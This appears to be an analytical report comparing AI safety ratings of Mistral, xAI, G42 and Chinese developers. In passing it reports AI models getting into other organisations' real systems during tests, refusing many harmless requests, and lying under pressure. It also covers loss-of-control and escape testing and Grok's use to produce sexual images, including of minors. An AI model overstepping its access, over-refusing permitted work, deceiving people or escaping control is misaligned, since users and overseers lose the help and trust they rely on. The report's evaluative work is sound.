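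The scores show no clear sign of favouritism. G42 is only one point above the median on identifying and analysing risks, and readers can check the three marks of 90% against SaferAI's published reasons. G42's governance score would have to fall from 38% to 26% for it to tie with Meta overall. Still, nobody without a stake in the framework has scored G42 in any of the other three rankings, and an outside marker could settle the question fairly easily.

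Even if the scores are accurate, a second doubt remains about what they show. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the "frontier five" (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues, who use that term, suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a promise to protect weights from state-sponsored thieves requires little work until a company has a model that triggers it.

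G42's yearly audit is a better test because it is due regardless of what the company's models can do. If G42 published the auditors' findings, outsiders could begin to tell which interpretation is right.

### Why Mistral came last

Mistral scored 0.33 in FLI's July 2026 index, with a D- in information sharing and an F in every other domain. These letter grades slightly understate the reviewers' assessment. A score of 0.33 means that the six domain grades add up to about 2 points, and a D- accounts for less than half of that, so at least one reviewer must have given Mistral better than an F in another domain.

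FLI asks Mistral to publish a safety framework and a governance structure, improve its weak results on safety benchmarks, and engage seriously with existential safety. It says the company's leaders consistently downplay and sometimes dismiss frontier risk instead of presenting a strategy for keeping advanced AI under control.

Mistral got this result partly because it did not respond to FLI's survey. Tegmark said that FLI had contacted the company about the survey "many, many times", according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. But the benchmark results come from tests of Mistral's models, so completing the survey would not have changed them.

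The Transparency Index puts Mistral near the bottom for different reasons. Mistral's score fell from 55 in May 2024 to 18 in December 2025, and it earned none of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered its score somewhat. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report, but its score fell by only 5 points, compared with 37 for Mistral.

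Twelve of Mistral's 18 points concern how people use its model. It satisfies four of the five indicators on safeguards for products and customers, as many as Meta and more than xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek. That fits Mistral's business of building custom AI tools for companies. FLI has no indicator devoted to safeguards of this kind.

### A framework the public may not see

Wan and colleagues confirm that Mistral has fully signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Mistral is the only EU-based company in their index and scores lowest of the seven full signatories.

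The Code offers developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories whose models pose systemic risk must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Code encourages publication but does not require it. Mistral could therefore have given the AI Office a framework that FLI's reviewers have not seen.

If Mistral has an unpublished safety framework, its F for safety frameworks reflects a lack of public evidence and possibly not of safety practice. That would only partly excuse Mistral, because it pledged in Seoul to publish a framework. It could also have described any private framework in its answers to FLI's survey.

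### Mistral's answer

When the news agency AFP asked Mistral about its last place, the company replied that FLI's framework does not suit its approach to developing AI models. AFP's report, carried by eNCA, adds that Mistral makes open models. If the company meant that openness lowered its rank, this explains little of the result, because open weights clearly hurt a developer on only one of FLI's indicators, and Meta publishes both open models and a safety framework.

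The deeper dispute is over which risks deserve attention. In 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the fascination with AI outsmarting humans "very religious" (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). He did not believe in artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Someone who does not believe in such systems has no reason to write a plan for controlling them.

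Mensch's more recent argument is about present failures. In September 2026 he said that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He wants companies to contain AI agents, which can do unexpected things when they have many tools, and says that Mistral supplies its business customers with systems for monitoring these agents. His concern is reasonable, since Anthropic had described in July three tests in which its models reached the internet and got into other organisations' real systems.

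Mensch's statements make it harder for Mistral to argue that a developer behind the frontier needs less elaborate precautions. He told CNBC that the American lead is "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models should close much of the gap. Constantin also reports that the company is raising money to train larger models and has no plans to slow down. A company that expects to catch up will need the same precautions as its rivals, and FLI is asking Mistral to write them down beforehand.

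FLI counts military work among possible current harms, but Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has defended it. In May 2026, after Pope Leo warned against the use of AI in warfare, Mensch told reporters that Europe needs its own capabilities because its adversaries are using AI, RTÉ reported. More evidence about Mistral's contracts would not settle whether supplying European armies should lower the company's grade.

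### How the choice of companies changes the headline

The table gives each ranking's top three among all the companies it covers, and then among the frontier five alone.

| Ranking | All companies | Frontier five only |
|---|---|---|
| FLI (July 2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| AI Lab Watch (July 2025) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
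| SaferAI (March 2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| Transparency Index (December 2025) | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |

The main finding of the Transparency Index is that business suppliers are far more open than the famous laboratories, but if only five companies are compared, it becomes that Anthropic leads again. The ranking also depends on which companies count as frontier developers. If the test were membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, Amazon would qualify and take third place from OpenAI.

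The index's average also depends on which companies are included. It fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues present as a decline in transparency. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, all scored for the first time in 2025, average 24. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 46, so their addition accounts for roughly 5 of the 17 points lost.

Company selection also shaped a striking headline about Mistral. FLI uses the term "European dissonance" for the contrast between Europe's leadership in AI regulation and the last place of its top AI company. This contrast is based on a single developer, because Mistral is the only European company on a list that had to include at least one.

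## xAI: credit for written limits, failure on conduct

In mid-2025, SaferAI gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by far the highest score of five leading developers on one criterion, setting a risk tolerance. A year later, xAI ranked seventh of nine in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index, with an F for current harms. SaferAI was scoring what xAI had written, while FLI's reviewers also considered how people had used xAI's Grok models.

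### The sentence that earned 57%

SaferAI says a company's risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept) should ideally combine a severity with a probability, such as at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. In SaferAI's July 2025 scores, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, xAI got 57% for setting a risk tolerance, Meta 24%, OpenAI 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 3%.

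xAI owed this score to one sentence in its draft safety framework of February 2025. In that draft, xAI (2025) promised to focus on requests to Grok that pose "a foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Grok would apply heightened safeguards to such requests. These figures are much lower than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

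Still, the sentence determines which requests Grok should treat with extra care, not how much risk xAI will accept when it releases a model. It also gives no probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a hundred deaths and a one-in-ten-thousand chance might both count as "non-trivial". It covers only misuse, although xAI names loss of control as the other major risk.

Despite its 57%, xAI was not a leader overall. It scored 18%, the lowest of the five, on the next group of criteria, which covers turning a tolerance into measurable thresholds. Its total for risk analysis was 31%, level with Google DeepMind and behind Meta and OpenAI.

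### The same sentence, scored again

xAI kept the sentence almost word for word in its final framework of August 2025, but Stelling and colleagues gave the final version only 13% for risk tolerance.

| What SaferAI looks for | Draft (July 2025 scores) | Final (March 2026 scores) |
|---|---|---|
| A tolerance stated at least in words | 90% | 50% |
| A tolerance in numbers, or a scenario with a probability | 75% | 0% |
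| A severity multiplied by a probability, both in numbers | 50% | 0% |
| A process for setting the tolerance | 0% | 0% |
| Risk tolerance overall | 57% | 13% |

The first three rows share 80% of the weight equally, and the fourth has the remaining 20%.

A stricter criterion may explain the drop in the first row. In mid-2025 the tolerance had to cover "most" risks, and by March 2026 it had to cover "all". Stelling and colleagues marked xAI down for having no limit on loss of control. They attribute both zeros to the missing probability, but the sentence never had one, so the earlier 75% and 50% look too generous. The new scores are not quite consistent either, because OpenAI got 10% in the second row for its definition of severe harm, which has no probability attached.

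Risk tolerance makes up 8.75% of SaferAI's total, so the new reading lowered xAI's total by nearly four points. With the old score, xAI would be about level with Google DeepMind at 20%. It has 16% and ties with NVIDIA for eighth place. This is largely an evidence disagreement between two editions of the same ranking, because SaferAI read the same passage differently the second time.

### From draft to final framework

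xAI had promised a final framework within three months of the draft. It missed that deadline, as TechCrunch reported in May in an article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. xAI (2025) published the final version on 20 August, six months after the draft.

The draft had included example limits on a model's scores in tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. Four of these limits appear below, next to the scores xAI gave for comparison.

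| Test | Example limit | Score of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory skills) | 15% | 35.4% (best model, January 2025) |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% (leading model, 2024) |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity knowledge) | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) |

These numbers were placeholders for limits that xAI would choose later, and the draft applied only to models not yet in development. Existing models had already exceeded all four numbers, so as limits on raw capability they would have ruled out almost any new frontier model. xAI may have meant scores with safeguards switched on, since a model that refuses dangerous questions gets fewer of them right.

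xAI dropped these limits from its final framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's limits on cybersecurity tests. The limits were so low that this is less damning than it sounds, but xAI could have explained why it removed them.

In their place, xAI set two conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records both as quantitative thresholds. The final framework has no numerical limit for cyberattacks. xAI relies on Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests, and cites outside assessments that its models were less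 capable at hacking than a human professional.

The change is defensible because counting the dangerous questions a model answers measures public exposure more directly than testing what the model knows, and because the new conditions applied immediately. However, a low answer rate is weak evidence of how much harm the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards or stole its weights. The honesty condition is also very lenient. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

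Other changes weakened xAI's commitments. In the draft, xAI promised to have qualified outsiders attack Grok's safeguards, and planned to name a person responsible for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The final framework does not promise outside testing and mentions people responsible for risks only in general terms. It also says that xAI "may" take certain steps in an emergency, where the draft said it "would".

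SaferAI lowered xAI's governance scores accordingly. In the July 2025 scores reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, xAI got 75% for naming risk owners and 50% for involving external auditors. By March 2026 those scores had fallen to 25% and 10%, and its governance total had dropped from 23% to 16%.

### Good on dangers, poor on remedies

xAI's 5% for risk treatment is the lowest of SaferAI's twelve companies. This category covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and monitoring. Anthropic got the highest score, 41%.

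xAI did better at describing how things could go wrong. Its framework lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok should withhold detailed help, from planning an attack to carrying out laboratory methods. Stelling and colleagues call this the industry's leading practice. If risk treatment did not count, xAI would average 20% and overtake Google DeepMind, at 18%.

For example, xAI states that its security is good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. SaferAI gave xAI 25% for setting that standard and 0% for the measures needed to meet it, because xAI described none.

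Neither score depends on whether the claim is true. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch checked it against events. On the day xAI made the claim, news broke that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later, Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Neither incident involved an outsider stealing a model, but Stein-Perlman argues that a company very vulnerable to its own staff is also vulnerable to outsiders, because a motivated outsider could compromise an insider. When Stein-Perlman reposted the criticism a week later, xAI had not replied.

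### The missing model card and a broken policy

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. When Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed or would appear, the company did not respond. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and whose Center for AI Safety later organised the statement against Anthropic, denied that xAI had done no safety testing. Hendrycks said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no details of the results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards, as Fortune pointed out.

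Stelling and colleagues use the missing card as their example of a company failing to follow through on its framework. That is a little harsh, because xAI wrote only in the draft that it "may publish" test results. Still, the delay left users and outside researchers without safety results for a model already in use.

In a clearer breach, xAI violated its final framework soon after publishing it, when it released a model called Grok Code Fast 1, The Information reported from company documents. Stein-Perlman had noticed that xAI had violated the policy and accused it of "trying to do so quietly". California had just passed SB 53, a law that requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

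None of these episodes lowers xAI's score from SaferAI, which takes each framework at face value.

xAI has since published more. xAI (2025) replaced the August framework on 31 December with one written to comply with the California law. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assessed a newer model for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. xAI (2026) issued another framework, effective 30 June 2026, in which the company calls itself xAI LLC. SaferAI's March 2026 scores are for the August 2025 version, and FLI stopped collecting evidence before the June version took effect.

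### How xAI fell from fourth to seventh

xAI fell steeply in FLI's index, but the timing does not fit the simple explanation that the image incidents caused the fall. The grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), its December *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), and the July 2026 edition.

| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
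| Risk assessment | F | D | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D | F |
| Information sharing | C+ | C | D |
| Overall score | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Place | 4th of 7 | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |

xAI already had an F for current harms in December 2025, when it was still fourth. Its score could have dropped further within that F, but this would explain at most about 0.12 of the 0.52 points it lost by July. Governance and information sharing each fell by a full letter grade, and together they account for roughly two thirds of the loss.

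Part of the reason may be that xAI disclosed less to the raters. In 2026 it did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey, for the first time since the index began. Returning the survey counts towards information sharing, and many of its questions concern whistleblowing, which dominates the governance domain. xAI also did not write its own report for the Transparency Index, where it scored only 14.

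Its fourth place had also been precarious. In December, only 0.19 points separated xAI from Alibaba in eighth.

### The sexualised images

The reviewers said they gave the F in July 2026 because of Grok's reported role in producing sexual images. They cited reports of mass generation of child sexual abuse material and of people using Grok to "nudify" others, including minors. The 2026 edition was the first to include an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies respond to them.

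The TechCrunch article of May 2025 had already mentioned a report that Grok would undress photos of women when asked. Three months later, xAI argued in its final framework that making Grok available on the social network X exposed it to public scrutiny, and that the company monitored interactions there and responded rapidly to risks. The later reports are strong evidence against that argument, at least for this kind of harm.

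The F may also have lowered xAI's rank. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- for current harms. A C- would have raised xAI's overall score by 0.17 to 0.28 points, possibly enough to pass both companies and finish fifth.

xAI's framework concentrates on events that kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A sexualised picture of a child is far below both thresholds, so SaferAI's ratings would have missed the images even if xAI had kept every promise.

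### Promises, conduct or different harms

The raters do not seem to disagree much about the facts. Stelling and colleagues report the missing model card and the dropped limits but leave them out of the score. FLI's reviewers used SaferAI's evidence on frameworks, and both raters put xAI's framework last among the five developers they both cover. FLI's reviewers found some useful threat modelling and thresholds in it, but called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI names nobody with clear authority to act on them.

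The two raters therefore differ mainly because only FLI grades test results, disclosure and documented harm to individuals. How much that harm should count relative to a possible catastrophe depends on one's values.

Written commitments deserve some credit even when a company breaks them. Stein-Perlman could show that Grok Code Fast 1 violated xAI's policy only because xAI had written the policy down. SaferAI could likewise check each new release against the developer's own framework and publish the result next to the score.

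## DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in Western ratings

The three Chinese developers in these rankings publish very little about severe risks, and the raters treat this differently. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. AI Lab Watch gave its lowest score, 1%, to DeepSeek in July 2025 and did not cover the other two. SaferAI rates none of them because none has published a safety framework. The Transparency Index gives DeepSeek 32 points, one more than Meta, and gives Alibaba 26. It does not score Z.ai.

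### Open about models, quiet about risk

DeepSeek earned only 2 of its 32 points on the 17 indicators about risks, safeguards and monitoring, and the other 30 on the remaining 83 indicators. Alibaba earned no points on the 17 and 26 on the remaining 83, compared with 28 for Meta and 23 for OpenAI on the same 83. Neither Chinese company wrote its own report for the index.

DeepSeek can therefore get 32 points in one ranking and 1% in another without the raters disagreeing about any fact, because their criteria differ and AI Lab Watch covered only extreme risks. General secrecy also seems a poor explanation for DeepSeek's low safety scores, since the company discloses more than OpenAI does on topics other than risk.

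### Large swings in score, small changes in rank

The table gives FLI's grades for July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, in that order. Alibaba joined the index in December 2025.

| Domain | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F, D, F | F, D+, F | D, F |
| Current harms | D, D+, D- | D, D, C- | D+, C- |
| Safety frameworks | F, F, F | F, D-, D- | F, D- |
| Existential safety | F, F, F | F, F, F | F, F |
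| Governance and accountability | D+, D, F | D+, D, F | D+, D- |
| Information sharing | F, C-, D- | D, C-, D | D+, D |
| Overall score | 0.37, 1.02, 0.47 | 0.62, 1.12, 0.88 | 0.98, 0.87 |
| Place | 7th of 7, 7th of 8, 8th of 9 | 6th, 5th, 5th | 8th, 6th |

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half, but it always ranked last or second to last. In July 2025 its whole score came from its grades for current harms and governance, so its four F grades must have been worth close to zero. By December the sum of its six domain scores had risen by about 3.9 points, with about 1.7 of those points from information sharing and about 1.0 from risk assessment.

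Little in DeepSeek's conduct explains a rise that large. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted in December that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had contributed to national standards. FLI had also moved its public policy indicator from the governance domain to the information sharing domain, where it added three indicators on voluntary pledges. Those three cannot have helped DeepSeek much, since it had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU's code of practice.

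A more likely cause is a briefing on Chinese regulation, which reviewers received for the first time in December. In their comments on information sharing, they credited DeepSeek and Alibaba for work on national standards, and Chinese law for making companies report incidents.

The grading of risk assessment seems to have changed more than the companies did. In December, FLI's staff found nothing from DeepSeek or Alibaba on any of the domain's six indicators, which include tests for dangerous capabilities and rewards for finding flaws. Both companies still got 1.00, a D. In July 2026 the staff again found nothing, and both companies got an F. On FLI's grading scale, a D means "fragmented assessments" and an F means "no credible assessment", so the December grades look generous.

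Reviewers were stricter with the leading companies in July too. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ for risk assessment. Two of December's eight reviewers had left by then and a new one had joined. These changes could have moved the averages noticeably, but outsiders cannot check this without the individual grades.

### Z.ai's answers to the survey

Z.ai's fall in risk assessment is better supported. It answered FLI's survey in the latest two editions, while DeepSeek and Alibaba answered neither. In December, Z.ai told FLI that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under the industry ministry, had tested its model for "general safety issues". It said it had given testers a version without safety training or filters, set no limit on their queries and let them publish without its approval after the model's release. FLI called Z.ai the only company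 that allowed evaluators to publish uncensored results.

For the July 2026 edition, Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside testing of its newer model, GLM-5, before release. Z.ai may have dropped the practice, or it may have counted the same arrangement differently because FLI had reworded the survey to ask about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company. FLI does not explain why Z.ai's answer changed.

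The December answers also helped Z.ai in other domains. Reviewers credited its safety team, a plan it was developing for existential risk, and a promise to show regulators its system prompts if a model proved unacceptably risky. In July, though, its answer about testing left it with the same F as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had told FLI nothing. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba overall. Based on these results alone, a company would have little reason to fill in the next survey.

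Z.ai also lost credit for how it presented a result. It reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. FLI's staff noted the score but considered it unrelated to risk assessment. They listed the same test among Anthropic's cyber risk evaluations because Anthropic had used it to judge how dangerous its model was. The distinction is reasonable, since a high score in a technical report only promotes the model unless the company considers what an attacker could do with the skill. Still, Z.ai evidently had the means to test for some dangerous capabilities.

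### The briefing on Chinese law

With its July 2025 scores, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave only a warning that it was grading companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. FLI used the December briefing to try to reduce the resulting bias, and expanded it for July 2026. The briefing sorts Chinese rules by how binding they are.

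| Type | Examples of what it covers | Consequences for companies |
|---|---|---|
| National laws and rules | Filing algorithms with the state, security assessments before release, content labels, incident reports | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension, loss of licence |
| Local regulations | Mostly promotion of the industry, with some ethics reviews for high-risk uses | Loss of subsidies, computing vouchers or places in pilot schemes |
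| Voluntary technical standards | Methods for assessing a model's security and handling training data | No direct penalty, but regulators use them to judge compliance with binding rules |
| Drafts | A Shanghai draft names help with biological weapons and self-replication as high-risk capabilities | None until adopted |
| Policy guidance | Regular testing for loss of control | No legal penalty, but possible loss of subsidies or state contracts |

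The labelling rules are the most detailed part. A provider must put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated content that could mislead the public. It must also embed data in each file to identify the content as AI-generated and name the provider. Nobody may remove the marks. Reviewers praised these rules in December.

FLI's watermarking indicator is supposed to assess what companies have implemented. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, FLI's staff entered "Yes" and cited China's national standard, adding in July that the government was enforcing it. They cited no check of whether content from these companies carries the marks. The three companies got credit because a law exists, while Anthropic, xAI and Mistral got none because FLI found no text watermark.

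The briefing is much less favourable on extreme risks. It tells reviewers that no national regulation or standard explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or sets out how to assess them. That is slightly too strong, because the December briefing also describes a voluntary national standard that lists weapons development and loss of control among the sources of risk. However, no binding national rule covers these risks. Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk applications, but the rule does not apply to any of the three companies, whose models are registered in Beijing and Zhejiang.

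### Obeying the law or waiting for it

The briefing could be read to mean that Chinese developers are safer than their published documents suggest. American companies make voluntary promises partly because the law has required little of them. A Chinese company answers to a regulator that can take its product off the market, and may see no reason to publish a policy as well. FLI suggests that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because of what regulators expect. It adds that nobody knows whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft rules.

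Some of FLI's reviewers were harsher in July 2026, writing that deferring entirely to government guidance on highly advanced AI is "complete passivity". FLI made this criticism of all three companies in identical words, along with a comment that their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment and not independent safety leadership.

The criticism fits Z.ai less well than DeepSeek or Alibaba. FLI also credited Z.ai with some proactive safety research, which is hard to reconcile with complete passivity. In December, FLI had counted Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as a step forward. Deferring in an emergency is different from having no plan of one's own, but a company could reasonably find FLI's advice confusing.

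The first reading is persuasive on labelling, privacy and incident reporting, because a legal duty backed by a fine is probably worth more than a page on a company's website, provided that the state enforces it. The harsher reading is stronger on extreme risks, because there are no rules yet for a company to comply with. A Chinese developer might reply that the government has signalled that it intends to write such standards, but until it does, only the company is in a position to run the tests before release.

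In July 2025, FLI reminded Z.ai of the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, but a year later the company still had none. Chinese law does not excuse this, because Z.ai made the promise voluntarily.

The contrast between Western promises and Chinese law is also becoming less useful, because developers on both sides are now subject to law. FLI's latest briefing covers American state laws too. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, whereas the binding Chinese rules in the briefing mostly concern content, data and security.

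Part of this dispute is about values, namely whether a company does enough by obeying the law or must go beyond it. But the three companies would score poorly either way. If FLI dropped safety frameworks and existential safety, the two domains where voluntary documents matter most, DeepSeek would score at most about 0.7 and Z.ai about 1.15, while Google DeepMind would still score at least 2.1.

### Where silence matters least

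FLI's current harms domain relies heavily on tests that outsiders run on the models, so a developer's silence lowers its score less there. The table gives the July 2026 results. Higher scores are better in the first three rows. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench are Stanford tests of how models respond to harmful requests, and TrustLLM covers traits such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety's set includes tests of honesty under pressure and resistance to attack.

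| Test | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| TrustLLM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Center for AI Safety set (lower is better) | 60.2 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 57.7 | 42.3 |
| FLI grade for current harms | D- | C- | C- | C | C |

Of the eight companies tested, Alibaba has the highest HELM Safety score and Z.ai has the highest AIR-Bench score. Both got a C- for current harms, which is their best grade in any domain and one step below Google DeepMind's C. Their overall scores across the six domains are more than a full point below Google DeepMind's. Much of that gap comes from domains where reviewers depend on what a company publishes.

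Z.ai's result needs some caution because AIR-Bench rewards refusals, and Z.ai's model may be refusing many harmless requests. The model scored only 0.46 on a part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model stays helpful as well as harmless, where no other company scored below 0.75.

DeepSeek's D- is harder to justify from these numbers. The Future of Life Institute groups DeepSeek with Mistral as performing much worse than the other companies, but DeepSeek's averages are close to Google DeepMind's on every test except HELM Safety. Even that gap seems to come from an inconsistency in how the averages were calculated. Google DeepMind's average of 0.87 matches its individual results only without a test of social bias, on which its model scored zero. DeepSeek's average includes that test, on which it scored 0.49. Leaving the test out for both companies would put DeepSeek slightly ahead.

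DeepSeek's model has serious weaknesses. It got the worst possible score for refusing hazardous virology questions, though Google DeepMind, Z.ai and Alibaba were all within two points of it. It scored 90.9 on resistance to malicious instructions, where lower is better, compared with 68.0 for Google DeepMind and 41.5 for OpenAI. Reviewers may also have weighed evidence other than benchmarks, but open weights can hardly explain DeepSeek's grade, because Z.ai also publishes the weights of its flagship model and got a C-.

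### Telling a silent company from an unsafe one

Language barriers probably explain only a little of the low scores. FLI says it used consistent search methods for every company but does not mention searching in Chinese, so its staff may have missed some documents. But they did use Chinese sources, including a government notice that Z.ai's chatbot had collected more information than users had authorised. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and would be well placed to notice a major omission.

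Disclosure habits probably matter more. Chinese companies send filings and security assessments to regulators, which Western raters normally don't see. How much a lack of disclosure should lower a company's rating depends on how often companies that do test their models don't disclose it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers test for dangerous capabilities, and that 90% of those that don't test publish nothing on the subject. If 10% of those that do test also publish nothing, a silent company has a 10% chance of having tested. If 60% of them publish nothing, the chance is 40%. Silence is evidence that a company hasn't tested in both cases, but much weaker evidence in the second. A rater who gives silent Chinese and American companies the same grade is assuming that they have the same reasons to publish.

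In FLI's July 2026 governance grades, Alibaba got a D-, while Z.ai and DeepSeek each got an F. Reviewers cited a documented case in which Alibaba retaliated against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, but FLI knew of no such case at the other two. Alibaba may have scored higher because its code of ethics, which FLI had described in December, at least mentions channels for raising concerns. Reviewers disagreed about how to assess Z.ai and DeepSeek. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The absence of reports is weak reassurance, because employees with no safe way to complain may not report retaliation.

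FLI could make its grades more informative without new evidence. Its staff already distinguish between Z.ai, which said it commissioned no outside testing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, for which they found no public mention of any. The letter grades don't show this difference. FLI could mark grades that rest mostly on missing evidence, or publish a range for them. Readers could then tell that Z.ai's F for risk assessment reflects its practice, while DeepSeek's reflects FLI's lack of information.

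More outside testing would also help, and DeepSeek and Z.ai cannot easily prevent it because anyone can download their flagship models. Testers could measure how much those models help with an attack, but not whether the companies had checked this before release. The most useful evidence of that would be one of the security assessments that Chinese law already requires. Western raters would have to revise several of their F grades if the assessment included tests for help with weapons or for loss of control. If it covered only content and data, the charge of passivity would be hard to rebut.

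## Chinese developers as tested by Chinese and government bodies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment because it found no sign that the company tested its models for dangerous abilities. In November a test by Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, appeared, paid for by DeepSeek. Concordia had examined how far DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model, V4 Pro, could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, manipulate people, or escape human control.

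Other Chinese institutes and the American government also test models. Comparing their results is one way to check whether evaluators in two rival countries reach different conclusions about the same developers.

### Testing a model and grading a company

In a model test, evaluators give a model questions or tasks and score what the model does. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a server, while others measure safeguards, such as whether it refuses to help a person do so. Company raters mostly look at what the developer did: whether it ran such tests before release, what it published, and who could have stopped the launch.

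Alibaba does much better on model tests than on company practice. Its model had the top HELM Safety score, yet the Future of Life Institute gave the company an F for risk assessment. Alibaba ranks sixth overall, but it would tie with Z.ai for fourth, ahead of Meta, on current harms alone, where such tests count most.

The HELM score and the F can both be right. The model usually handled harmful requests well in the HELM test, but the score does not show whether Alibaba had measured how much the model could help an attacker who got past its refusals, or whether anyone at the company would have delayed the release if the findings had been alarming.

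### What Chinese companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. The commitments covered testing models and being more open about safety.

Chinese developers have published few safety test results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. Nine in 857 is very low, even though the count goes back to a time when such disclosures were rarer everywhere and the companies may have tested in private.

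Chinese developers' safety practices may be changing. Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). The same month, three Z.ai employees and five people at Concordia published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most capable open-weight models. The framework distinguishes "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, from "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. It argues that developers of open-weight models should set their warning triggers lower than other developers do, because nobody can monitor or recall a model once its weights are public.

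The document offers guidance to open-weight developers in general, so it does not fulfil Z.ai's Seoul promise of a framework for its own models. But because Z.ai helped write the guidance, the company will find it harder to explain not adopting it.

### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia also runs a platform that compares models from 15 developers in China and the West on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives each model separate scores for capability and safety and tracks a "Risk Index" for each of the four areas.

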